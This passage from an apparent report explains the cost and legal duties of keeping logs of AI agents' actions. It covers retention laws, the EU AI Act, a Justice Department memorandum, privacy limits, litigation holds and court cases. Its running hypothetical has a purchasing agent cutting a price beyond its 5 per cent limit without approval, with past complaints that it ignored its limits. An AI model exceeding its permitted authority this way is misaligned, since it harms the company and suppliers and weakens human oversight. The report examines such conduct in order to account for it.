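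### Paying people to read it

Suppose the large company has people review 0.1 per cent of its agents' actions, which is 1,000 a day. At three minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours a day, or 18,250 hours a year. At $150 an hour, close to the rate implied by KPMG's survey, they cost about $2.7 million a year, more than 1,200 times the cost of keeping the log.

The $150 rate may be too high for routine checks, because SOX budgets include outside consultants. But even if reviewers cost $50 an hour and storage cost ten times the assumed price, review would still be over 40 times as expensive as storage. A company that limits its logs to cut storage costs therefore saves little compared with the cost of review, though it may have other reasons to store less, such as privacy.

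A fixed percentage is also a strange way to decide how much to review, because it gives small companies much weaker assurance than large ones. By the formula for clean samples, if a review of 0.1 per cent of actions finds no exceptions, there could still be up to about 3,000 in the full year, whether the company takes 200,000 actions or 365 million. That would be 1.5 per cent of the bracket manufacturer's 200,000 actions, but less than one in 100,000 of the large company's.

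The large company could instead review a random sample of 6,000 actions a year for about $45,000. If it found no exceptions, it could be fairly confident that the exception rate was below 0.05 per cent. There could still be about 180,000 exceptions a year, so the cheaper review suits only actions that do little harm when they go wrong.

If the company uses automated checks instead, false alarms become the main expense. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and three minutes per alarm, clearing them would cost as much as the original review. Reducing that rate could therefore save far more than cheaper storage would.

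Lawsuits add a cost that depends on how easily staff can search the log. Before a company hands records to the other side, its lawyers usually check which are relevant and which are confidential. In one test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search of a plain log for a policy check returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the same events in a log with labelled fields returned just the relevant entry.

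If a plain search produced 10,000 entries and a lawyer charging $300 an hour spent a minute on each, the review would cost $50,000. If labelled fields reduced the number as much as they did in the test, the lawyer would read about 127 entries for around $630. A real saving would probably be smaller, because the researchers planted the events and chose the searches, and lawyers often have to look for things that no field records.

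### Fixed costs and costs per action

The table combines these estimates for a year without a lawsuit. It assumes the manufacturer runs the six controls suggested for its bracket agent, at KPMG's average of $4,200 each, and the large company runs 60. It also assumes an outside opinion costs as much as the company's own work on its controls. GAO's analysis of a 2013 survey roughly supports this last assumption, since auditors' fees made up almost half the total cost of section 404 at companies that needed the opinion.

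| Annual cost | Bracket manufacturer, 200,000 actions a year | Large company, 1 million actions a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping one year's log | $1 | $2,200 |
| One checkpoint a minute | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Human review of 0.1% of actions | $1,500 | $2.7 million |
| The company's own work on controls | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Outside opinion | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | about $53,000 | about $3.2 million |
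| Cost per action | 26 cents | 0.9 cents |

Only storage and review costs grow with the number of actions. Together they come to about three-quarters of a cent per action, nearly all of it for review. The other costs depend mainly on how many controls a company has. A company needs a new control when an agent gets a new kind of task, not when it does more of the same work.

The estimate could be far off, because an average SOX control may cost much more or less to run than a price limit on an agent, and the table leaves out the cost of engineers. But the difference in cost per action would remain under most reasonable assumptions, because the manufacturer spreads its fixed costs over far fewer actions. Small companies are at a similar disadvantage under SOX.

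The manufacturer would save nearly half the total cost if it were exempt from the outside opinion, but almost nothing if it were exempt from keeping a log. If its controls prevented one $40,000 dispute like the one over the brackets each year, the savings would cover everything in the table except the outside opinion.

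## Laws that require records to be kept

No general US law requires a company to log its AI agents' actions or forbids it to delete the logs. Retention laws mostly regulate particular activities, such as auditing accounts or selling securities, and they cover an AI agent only if it takes part in one of those activities. Logs cost so little to keep that few companies would delete them to save money, but companies may delete them for other reasons.

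### How a retention duty works

Retention laws differ in who must keep records, which records they cover, how long the duty lasts and whether the storage has to meet a standard:

| Law | Who must keep records | Which records | Minimum period | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Rule 2-06, under SOX | Auditors of listed companies and investment funds | Working papers and other documents with conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data | 7 years after the audit ends | No storage standard |
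| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Securities brokers and dealers | Ledgers, business communications, account records and many others | Mostly 3 or 6 years | Unalterable storage, or an audit trail that can recreate the original |
| EU AI Act, articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Logs that the system generates automatically | 6 months | Automatic recording |
| California's employment regulations | Employers with five or more employees | Personnel records and data from automated decision systems | 4 years | No storage standard |
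| US federal records law | Federal agencies | Information that documents the agency's business | Varies with the type of record | Any form can count as a record |

When a retention period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. A broker must keep an email to a customer for three years, but must keep a compliance manual until three years after it stops using the manual. The second method is better for an agent's standing instructions. If the bracket manufacturer wrote its agent's instructions two years before the overnight price cut, a three-year period counted from the day of writing would end only a year after the cut.

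A duty to keep records is also of limited use if nobody has to create them. A companion rule lists the records that brokers must make, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events. Neither applies to the manufacturer's purchasing agent. Tax law requires the manufacturer to keep records that support its tax return, and if it is a listed company, securities law requires it to keep books that reflect its transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. These duties cover the bracket order and the invoice, but they don't specifically require the company to keep the prompt, the model version or the market prices that the agent read.

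### Auditors' papers under SOX

Section 802 of SOX made it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation. It also required the SEC to write retention rules for auditors, and the SEC responded with Rule 2-06. The rule, in eCFR's *Retention of audit and review records*, also covers documents outside the formal working papers if they were created, sent or received in connection with the audit and contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data related to it.

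Auditors must keep these documents even if they are inconsistent with the final conclusions on a significant matter. *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews*, the SEC release that adopted the rule, explains that professional standards at the time mainly required papers that supported the auditor's report, while investigators would also need papers that challenged it. An association of state accountancy boards told the SEC that state lawyers often complained of receiving only the supporting documents.

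The first version of the rule would have covered anything that might "cast doubt" on the auditor's conclusions. Accounting firms objected that this could include every typing error and passing disagreement, and one commenter feared that it would deter auditors from asking legitimate questions. The SEC therefore limited the requirement to significant matters. Auditors can generally discard superseded drafts, notes of preliminary thinking, duplicates and voicemail, unless they contain inconsistent information about a significant matter.

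An audit firm that uses AI has to apply this distinction to a model that can produce dozens of drafts in a few minutes. Suppose its agent reports that three of 60 invoices have no delivery record and then, after someone rewrites the prompt, reports that all 60 match. If the agent hadn't received three of the files the first time, the firm could probably treat the first result as a preliminary view and discard it. If the agent had the same files both times, the firm would be wise to keep both results, because the first is evidence against the firm's conclusion.

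Rule 2-06 does little to preserve the manufacturer's own log. It places no duty on the audited company, and the SEC did not expect auditors to copy all the client records they examine. An auditor who tests 60 of an agent's 200,000 actions might keep the details of those 60 for seven years, while the manufacturer deletes its log of the other 199,940.

Section 802 of SOX prescribed five years, but another section required seven for papers that support the auditor's conclusions. The SEC chose seven years for both, partly because it expected most firms to keep everything for the longer period anyway. A company with several retention periods for its agent records may also want to apply the longest one to all of them, but those records are more likely than audit papers to contain a lot of other people's personal data.

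### Brokers' records and two kinds of storage

Rule 17a-4 is a more useful model for agent logs because it regulates the storage system as well as the retention period. According to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a broker must keep its incorporation papers and minute books for the life of the firm. It must keep most other records for three or six years, and many of them must be easily accessible for the first two. The records kept for three years include business communications and any approvals of them, written agreements, and evidence that someone has been given discretion over an account.

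An email to a client about a trade is a business communication whether an employee or an agent wrote it. It is less clear whether the rule covers the prompt behind the email or the model's discarded drafts. The SEC has fined many brokers whose staff discussed business on private messaging apps that the firms did not record, so letting an agent send messages through an unlogged tool would be risky for a broker.

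Until 2023, a broker that kept electronic records had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a broker may now instead use an ordinary business system, if the system keeps a complete audit trail showing every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The system must also be able to recreate the original record.

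Suppose a broker's AI agent records a price of $9.20 and an employee later changes it to $9.50. With unalterable storage, the first entry stays and the correction is a new entry. With an audit trail, the screen may show only $9.50, but the system must still keep the $9.20, the time of the change and the employee's name. A hash chain alone would not satisfy either option, because it can reveal that someone changed the entry but can't recover the original price.

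The storage system must also automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. This check would catch a file that failed to copy, but not an action whose record never reached the system.

Before the 2023 changes, a broker had to engage an outsider who could download its electronic records for regulators. It may now appoint one of its own senior executives instead, which makes access easier but less independent. The SEC also made cloud storage easier to use by letting a cloud company sign a promise not to obstruct regulators, provided the broker can reach its records without the company's help. A broker that had to ask a model provider for old prompts, or to decrypt them, would not meet that condition.

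Under the rule, a broker must keep its reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months or be able to produce them promptly on request. If the system has changed too much to reproduce a report, the broker must provide the settings that generated it. Settings alone are not enough to reproduce an AI agent's report, so the company has to save the original output.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

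The AI Act is unusual in requiring logs specifically from AI systems, though only from those it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. If the manufacturer also used its purchasing software to screen job applicants in Germany, the duty to keep logs would cover the screening but not the buying of brackets.

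The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

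For a hiring agent, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12 does not mention model versions, tool arguments or approvals. It also does not require storage that prevents or reveals editing, so Rule 17a-4 is much stricter on this point.

Article 19 sets the retention duty for providers, which develop a system or have it developed, and Article 26(6) sets it for deployers, which use the system in their work. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the provider's duty to keep logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar duty for logs under their control. When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the employer may control only part of the log and should find out from the vendor who is keeping the rest.

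Six months is short for a commercial dispute. The bracket supplier sued six months after the order, when a company that kept only the minimum would have been deleting its log of that night. A rejected job applicant may take even longer to discover that software made the decision. The words "appropriate to the purpose" may therefore require more than six months, but the Act doesn't specify how much more, so companies have to work it out.

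datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* adds that providers must tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give authorities access to them. Deployers may have trouble with the practical side. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but many cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

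*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July, giving companies more time to prepare. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law.

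### Hiring in California and prompts in federal agencies

California's rule is closer to a duty to keep the model's inputs and outputs. Since October 2025, the state's employment regulations have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years from the creation of the record or the employment decision, whichever is later. The term includes data that goes into or comes out of an automated decision system, and data used to customise it for the employer.

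Suppose a California manufacturer has an agent rank 300 applicants for a warehouse job. The rule would cover the applications, the ranking criteria and the scores, and probably any written reasons for the scores. It would still apply if a human manager made the final choice, because the regulations also cover systems that help people decide. But the duty applies to records that the employer creates or receives, so it is less clear whether it covers data that stays with a vendor. An employer whose model provider retains no data would be safest keeping its own copy.

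Under federal law, information in any form is a record if a federal agency made or received it in the course of public business and it is worth preserving, for instance as evidence of a decision. A prompt telling an agent how to rank applications for a grant would probably qualify, because the instructions helped determine who received public money, but a prompt asking a model to shorten a routine email rarely would.

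Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their dealings with AI. The law requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, but schedules approved by the National Archives set the retention periods and often let an agency destroy intermediate material once it has a final record. If an official asks an agent for ten rankings and files only the last, an outsider may never learn how the first nine differed.

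### The Justice Department's memorandum

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors in a memorandum to consider whether a company can use its records to account for what its AI did. The memorandum is guidance for evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026), so it applies to ordinary users of agents, such as the bracket manufacturer, if they come under federal investigation.

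The memorandum refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the term that a September presidential order requires federal agencies to use. Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memorandum ties this term to the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to cover many everyday business tools, even though the term suggests only the most advanced models.

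Prosecutors are to ask whether the records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and what the people around it did, including their instructions, their decisions and any warnings they received. For the bracket night, the account of what people did would include the manager's request, any buyer's approval and any earlier complaint that the agent was ignoring its limits. A log of tool calls alone would omit most of that.

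The memorandum suggests practical questions, such as whether people independent of the work could reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. The manufacturer might do badly on the first question if only its purchasing team could connect the agent's log with the contract system's history.

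The memorandum tells prosecutors to examine choices such as zero data retention, and to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the use and whether the company kept other evidence. A manufacturer that turned off the provider's storage would have a good answer if it kept full prompts and outputs in a log that its purchasing team couldn't alter, but not if it kept only the agent's morning summaries.

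The Justice Department's memorandum on corporate use of AI does not require companies to keep records. Its cover page, quoted in Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026), disclaims any new legal obligation and any required "recordkeeping procedure". The memorandum supplements the department's guidance on corporate compliance. The department added questions about AI to that guidance in 2024, telling prosecutors to consider the extent of human involvement and whether the company had assessed the risks of its technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024).

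Keeping poor records is not in itself an offence, although Robinson notes exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to have controls against money laundering. Prosecutors may find a company's controls deficient without having shown that anyone intended a crime. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability either. But giving a task to an agent does not protect people who knowingly took part in a crime, or who deliberately avoided finding out about it where the law treats that as equivalent to knowing.

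Companies have an incentive to keep records because prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges and how to settle a case. Smalley reports that prosecutors may credit a programme that gave AI appropriate attention even if it failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected the problem early enough to fix and report it. A company without usable records would find it hard to show that it had done so.

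The memorandum also tells prosecutors to look at what a company allowed its AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" do not on their own establish that a programme is effective. This is consistent with Jing's tests, in which written instructions did little to stop dangerous actions.

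It is too early to know how much difference the memorandum will make, because prosecutors have not had time to apply it, the department may revise it, and the word "reasonable" leaves prosecutors plenty of room for judgement. The memorandum would not directly affect the supplier's $40,000 claim, which is a private contract dispute. But a company can't know in advance which of its agent's actions will attract a federal investigation, so it may decide to keep better records of all of them.

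### Reasons to keep less

Agent logs contain personal data that nobody meant to collect. The bracket log includes the manager's message and the name and email address of the supplier's salesperson. If the agent searched the manager's inbox for the contract, the log may also include a colleague's request for sick leave.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may do with such data. Under the principle of data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. Under storage limitation, it may not keep the data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. Serious breaches of the regulation can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Britain's version of the GDPR has the same two principles.

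The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, but the obligation must arise under EU or member-state law. The Justice Department's memorandum would not qualify, because it is American and because it imposes no obligation. A company subject to both legal systems would usually have to rely on its legitimate interest in keeping the records and weigh that against the interests of the people in them. The mere possibility of a lawsuit is a weak reason to keep the request for sick leave for seven years. Robinson lists as an open question how retention choices made for privacy reasons would be treated under the memorandum.

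Contracts and professional duties can also limit storage. The manufacturer may have promised to keep a supplier's prices confidential, and if every logged prompt includes the full contract, there are many more copies to protect. If the agent reads a lawyer's advice, the log may expose that advice to people who shouldn't see it.

A single break-in could expose all the logs, because they are stored in one place. A company with a steady flow of actions holds 28 times as much text if it keeps logs for seven years instead of 90 days. The logs might also contain passwords that staff pasted into prompts, or enough detail about approval limits to help someone evade them.

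Zero data retention leaves thieves one fewer place to find the data, but it also leaves the provider without a copy that outsiders could use to check the manufacturer's log.

### Tiered retention for the purchasing agent

A company can reduce this conflict by keeping the short facts in the log that prove an action for years and deleting the long text around them sooner, since that text contains most of the personal and confidential data. It can keep the text longer if something about the action suggests that people will ask about it later.

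The time a supplier has to sue is a sensible starting point for deciding how long to keep the purchasing agent's records. In nearly all US states, a party to a sale of goods normally has four years from a breach of contract to bring a claim. The tax authority usually has three years to question a return, or six if the return omitted a large amount of income. The periods below are examples that add a margin to these limits, and a company would need to adjust them for its own contracts and the places where it operates.

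| Tier | Contents | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction documents | Contract, order, email to the supplier, delivery record, invoice | 7 years, or 5 years after the contract ends if that is later |
| Action records | Agent and model version, tool and arguments, policy check, approval, result, times, shared identifier | 5 years |
| Standing material | Agent instructions, tool definitions, purchasing policy, approval limits | Until 5 years after last use |
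| Full text of flagged actions | Prompts, data read, model outputs and any written reasoning | 5 years |
| Full text of other actions | The same | 1 year |
| Technical data | Connection errors, repeated requests, performance figures | 30 days |

Software would flag any price change above the 5 per cent limit, any request that a control blocked or a buyer refused, and any order that later led to a complaint. The full text for the 8 per cent bracket cut would therefore be kept for five years. The purchasing team should not be able to change the flags, because it could then have the text of its most embarrassing actions deleted first.

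If the software flags 5 per cent of actions, the amount of full text in storage at any time, measured in years of normal activity, is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2

The company would hold 76 per cent less text, the most sensitive part of the log, than if it kept everything for five years (1.2 years' worth instead of five). It would still have an action record for every transaction within the period for claims.

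The company has to design the log to allow deletion from the start, because once an entry is deleted from a simple hash chain, nobody can recalculate its hash. The software can avoid this by storing the full text separately and putting only its hash in the permanent action record, so that the chain can still be verified after the text is deleted. The software should add a random value to the text before hashing it and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise someone could guess a short message or an email address, hash the guess and see whether it matches. Unalterable storage can also allow deletion if the company sets an expiry date when it writes each file.

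Each deletion should leave a short entry giving the date and the rule that caused it. Without that entry, an investigator who found the hash but not the text couldn't tell whether the text was deleted routinely or to hide something.

Tiering still depends on predicting which actions will matter. Suppose a supplier sues three years after a 4 per cent price cut that no rule flagged. The manufacturer could prove the old and new prices, the agent's permission and the words of the email. It could no longer show which market prices the agent had read, or whether a misleading web page had influenced it. Keeping a random 1 per cent of unflagged text for longer would help the manufacturer study how the agent usually behaves, but the sample would have only a 1 per cent chance of including the disputed cut.

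The one-year period is also far too short if the company already has reason to expect a claim. The deletion software must therefore be able to exempt records by contract, person or date, and someone outside the purchasing team needs the authority to make those exemptions.

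## Preserving agent records when a lawsuit is expected

A company that expects a lawsuit has to suspend scheduled deletion before it erases the relevant records. With an agent's records, the company may have little time to do this. Suppose the manufacturer's agent cut the bracket price on the night of 3 March, and on 24 March the supplier writes that it never agreed to the new price and has consulted a lawyer. If the model provider deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days, it will delete its copy of that night's records on 2 April, so the manufacturer has nine days to save it.

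### From first complaint to release

The modern litigation hold comes largely from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. Laura Zubulake sued the bank for sex discrimination, and UBS had lost backup tapes and emails relevant to her claim. Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled in 2003 that the bank's duty to preserve evidence had begun by April 2001, four months before Zubulake filed a formal complaint, because her colleagues already expected her to sue. Some had labelled emails about her as legally privileged even though no lawyer was copied in. From that point, the bank should have suspended routine deletion and put a hold in place.

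Federal procedure still relies on this judge-made duty. Rule 37(e), rewritten in 2015, governs what a court may do when a party loses electronically stored information (ESI) but does not create a duty to preserve it. According to the law firm Kilpatrick's guide *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, no court has set a stricter standard for AI records than for other ESI.

The duty to preserve records can begin when a company receives a claim letter, a subpoena or notice of an investigation, or when it realises on its own that it may face a claim. The supplier's mention of a lawyer would probably be enough, though a routine query about the bracket price probably would not. If the manufacturer had itself found the unapproved cut and expected the supplier to sue over it, the duty might have begun before 24 March.

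Government investigations can also trigger the duty to preserve records. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission was examining possible consumer protection violations by Anthropic and OpenAI. Their duty began by the day the subpoenas arrived, and possibly earlier, since the investigation had started that summer. The subpoenas do not by themselves require the companies' customers to keep records.

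The hold should cover material that is relevant to the dispute and proportionate to it. Scheindlin wrote that a company must keep unique evidence that might be useful to its opponent, but not every email. Federal courts weigh the burden of producing evidence against its importance and the sum in dispute. For a $40,000 claim, the manufacturer should keep everything about the bracket contract and some evidence of how its price limit worked, but probably not the full text of every other purchase. The personal data in the agent's logs is a better reason to narrow the hold than the small cost of storing them.

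The company then sends a notice telling people what to keep. Kilpatrick cites a 2021 federal decision from Illinois which held that an instruction to "save everything" is not enough. The notice must explain where the material might be and tell people to turn off automatic deletion.

Someone also has to check that the hold is working. In 2004, Scheindlin found that UBS employees had deleted relevant emails even though the bank's lawyers had told them not to, and she held that lawyers must supervise compliance. A hold can also fail because of an honest mistake. Kilpatrick describes a New York Times employee who was told to preserve the newspaper's internal AI logs and assumed that the system kept them for a year, when it kept them for 90 days.

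When the dispute is over, the company releases the hold and resumes its ordinary deletion schedule. Without a formal release, employees may be afraid to delete the records, and the company will keep personal data it no longer needs.

England puts more of this into written rules. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) explains that the duty begins as soon as litigation is contemplated, and that solicitors must tell their clients about it. In the Business and Property Courts, a party must suspend deletion, write to relevant current and former employees, and take reasonable steps to stop third parties from destroying documents they hold for it. Parties there must also disclose documents they know harm their case, even if nobody asks for them, whereas US parties mostly respond to requests.

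A notice can fail in either country if its reader doesn't understand it. In *Provimi v Stour Bay* (2022), a company permanently deleted potentially relevant documents under its retention policy because an in-house lawyer, unfamiliar with English procedure, had misunderstood which ones to keep. As of August 2026, Lewis Silkin knew of no English ruling on preserving AI records.

### Records that disappear by themselves

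Part of UBS's problem was that people deleted emails, but agent records can disappear without anyone deleting them. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) warns that a notice to employees may be useless if the company's or vendor's settings keep overwriting the data. The hold therefore has to reach the people who control those settings.

Some information lasts much less than 30 days. At each step, the harness sends the model text that serves as its working memory. When this text gets too long, some harnesses replace the older parts with a summary, and many discard the rest when the session ends. The market prices that the agent read on 3 March may have existed in the company's systems for only a few minutes. The manufacturer didn't breach the duty to preserve by losing them, because it had no reason to expect a lawsuit at that time. But if the agent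 is still ordering brackets after 24 March, it keeps creating and discarding similar text while the duty applies.

Two older US cases offer some guidance on information this short-lived. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2004), engineers adjusted disk drives while watching a waveform on an oscilloscope, and each adjustment replaced the previous image. The court refused to penalise the failure to save the images, because the engineers had never had a business reason to keep them and saving them would have taken extraordinary effort.

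In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a site that helped people find files to download. TorrentSpy didn't log its visitors' requests, but the requests stayed in a server's temporary memory for up to about six hours. A magistrate judge held that this data counted as electronically stored information and ordered the site to start saving it, with users' internet addresses masked. She did not penalise TorrentSpy for failing to save it earlier, and she stressed that her ruling did not require every litigant to preserve temporary memory. Here, the data was central to the case, nothing else could replace it, and the site had not shown that saving it would be a great burden.

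The text an agent sends to a model is more like the TorrentSpy data than the oscilloscope images. It is already readable, software can copy it easily, and it may be the only evidence of what the agent read. The numbers a model calculates internally while producing each word are more like the images. They take up far more space, few people could interpret them, and a company that uses a provider's model normally doesn't receive them.

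### Logs held by a provider

A party in a US federal case must produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control". A company can therefore be responsible for records stored on someone else's servers. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, explains that control may mean a legal right to obtain the records or the practical ability to do so. Courts disagree about whether practical ability is enough.

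If the manufacturer's contract lets it download its prompts or ask for longer storage, it probably controls the provider's copy. It can better argue that it has no control if the provider keeps prompts only briefly to detect abuse and gives customers no access to them. The manufacturer should still ask the provider in writing to keep the prompts, because asking takes little effort and a refusal is evidence that it tried to preserve them.

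In *Bunnell*, some of TorrentSpy's traffic went through an outside company's servers. The judge held that the site controlled that data too, because it could choose where to send it. The manufacturer could similarly route its agent's traffic through a gateway that keeps a copy.

The supplier could subpoena the provider. But a provider that isn't party to the lawsuit usually has no duty to keep records for the case until a subpoena arrives, and the 30 days may well have passed by then.

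A recent trademark case shows that users have limited control over a provider's copies of files. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports on Alan Tillman, a defendant representing himself against Airbnb. The court's confidentiality order let him submit Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool only if he first certified certain safeguards, including that he could delete the files from the tool afterwards. Tillman gave a Codex agent access to a folder containing the files without certifying anything, and argued that he had uploaded nothing. He later said he could erase his own folder but couldn't vouch for storage and backups that the provider controlled.

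On 2 December 2026, the magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access to the files counted as submitting them. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay some of Airbnb's legal expenses. The dispute was about deleting records rather than preserving them, but a manufacturer under a hold might face the same difficulty if it lets an agent search the preserved files for relevant emails. The agent's provider may then acquire new copies that the manufacturer cannot inspect or promise to erase.

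### The OpenAI preservation order

The best-known order to preserve AI records came from the copyright lawsuits that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations in order to see how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of these conversations.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court order, and the publishers had given her reason to think that the number of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May she ordered the company to preserve and separate all output logs that it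 would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

The order applied to OpenAI's consumer and Team plans and to most companies that connected their own software to its models. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not apply to the Enterprise and Edu plans, or to customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI did not store. OpenAI would normally have removed deleted chats, and the inputs and outputs of other companies' software, within 30 days.

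In its objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" and argued that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people without evidence that this was necessary. Wang told the parties the order was "not forever" and the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

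OpenAI then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that he found it reasonable to infer that some users might delete chats because they had been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining chats would show less infringement than had occurred. The inference is plausible, but people also delete chats about their health or their marriages, and nobody had measured how many deletions were related to copyright.

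OpenAI's duty to save new chats mostly ended on 26 September 2025. Under the terms both sides agreed to in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI would keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It would also continue to save chats from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named. The agreement did not change OpenAI's ordinary duties under Rule 37(e).

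OpenAI had to produce only part of what it had preserved. The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, but the dispute later centred on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

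In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, and that it had deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

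The order is useful to the bracket manufacturer mainly as evidence that a US court will treat prompts and outputs as ESI and may suspend routine deletion despite privacy objections. It doesn't bind other courts. The defendant's own product was also the subject of that lawsuit, and Subject to Inquiry suggests that courts may treat a company differently if it only licenses an AI tool. Such a company may have less control over the data, and most of its chats will be unrelated to the dispute.

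OpenAI let only a small legal and security team access the data it preserved under the order, and only for legal purposes. A customer whose own log had failed in June 2025 therefore could not count on getting its prompts back, even though OpenAI still had them.

### No general duty to create a log

The duty to preserve covers only information that exists, so a hold can't recover market prices or an approval that the manufacturer's harness never stored. The supplier can question the manager under oath about what happened, but it can't make the manufacturer produce a record that nobody made. Unless another law required the records, a company could even decide not to log its agents and face no claim for losing evidence about what they did before it expected a dispute.

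A November 2026 ruling may appear to close this gap. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell and others over the flood risk at a fuel terminal in Connecticut. A research assistant to the foundation's expert witness, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used OpenAI's models to pick out relevant files from the documents Shell had produced. Shell asked for the prompts. The foundation replied that the model had run only search terms, which the foundation had already disclosed, and that nobody had kept a log.

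In May, a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts because the way an expert selects documents is part of her method. District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in full. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he added that an expert's report must give the basis for her opinions, and that prompts that determine which documents she reads are part of that basis. The foundation has until 18 December to comply.

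However, the order doesn't require the foundation to recreate lost prompts. If a diligent search finds nothing more, the foundation must say so in a signed response, and may face sanctions if that turns out to be untrue, according to the order as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026). Courts do not normally order a party to produce what it says does not exist. Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) explains that the magistrate judge wanted more than the foundation's word because Shell had a solid reason for doubt, since the assistant had himself used the word "prompt" in a sworn statement.

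A diligent search may have to go beyond the assistant's computer. He used the models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which may keep prompts for a time to monitor for abuse. Minerva26 argues that the foundation therefore has to ask Microsoft whether it still has them, and that the foundation may have breached its duty to preserve if nothing survives.

That second argument depends on timing. The foundation had sued in 2021 and the assistant did his work in 2025, so the duty already applied when the prompts were written. The bracket agent acted three weeks before the manufacturer had any reason to expect a dispute. The ruling also relies partly on a rule about expert reports, which a purchasing agent doesn't write. It therefore doesn't close the gap for an agent's everyday work, though it would matter if the manufacturer later hired an expert who used AI to analyse the agent's log.

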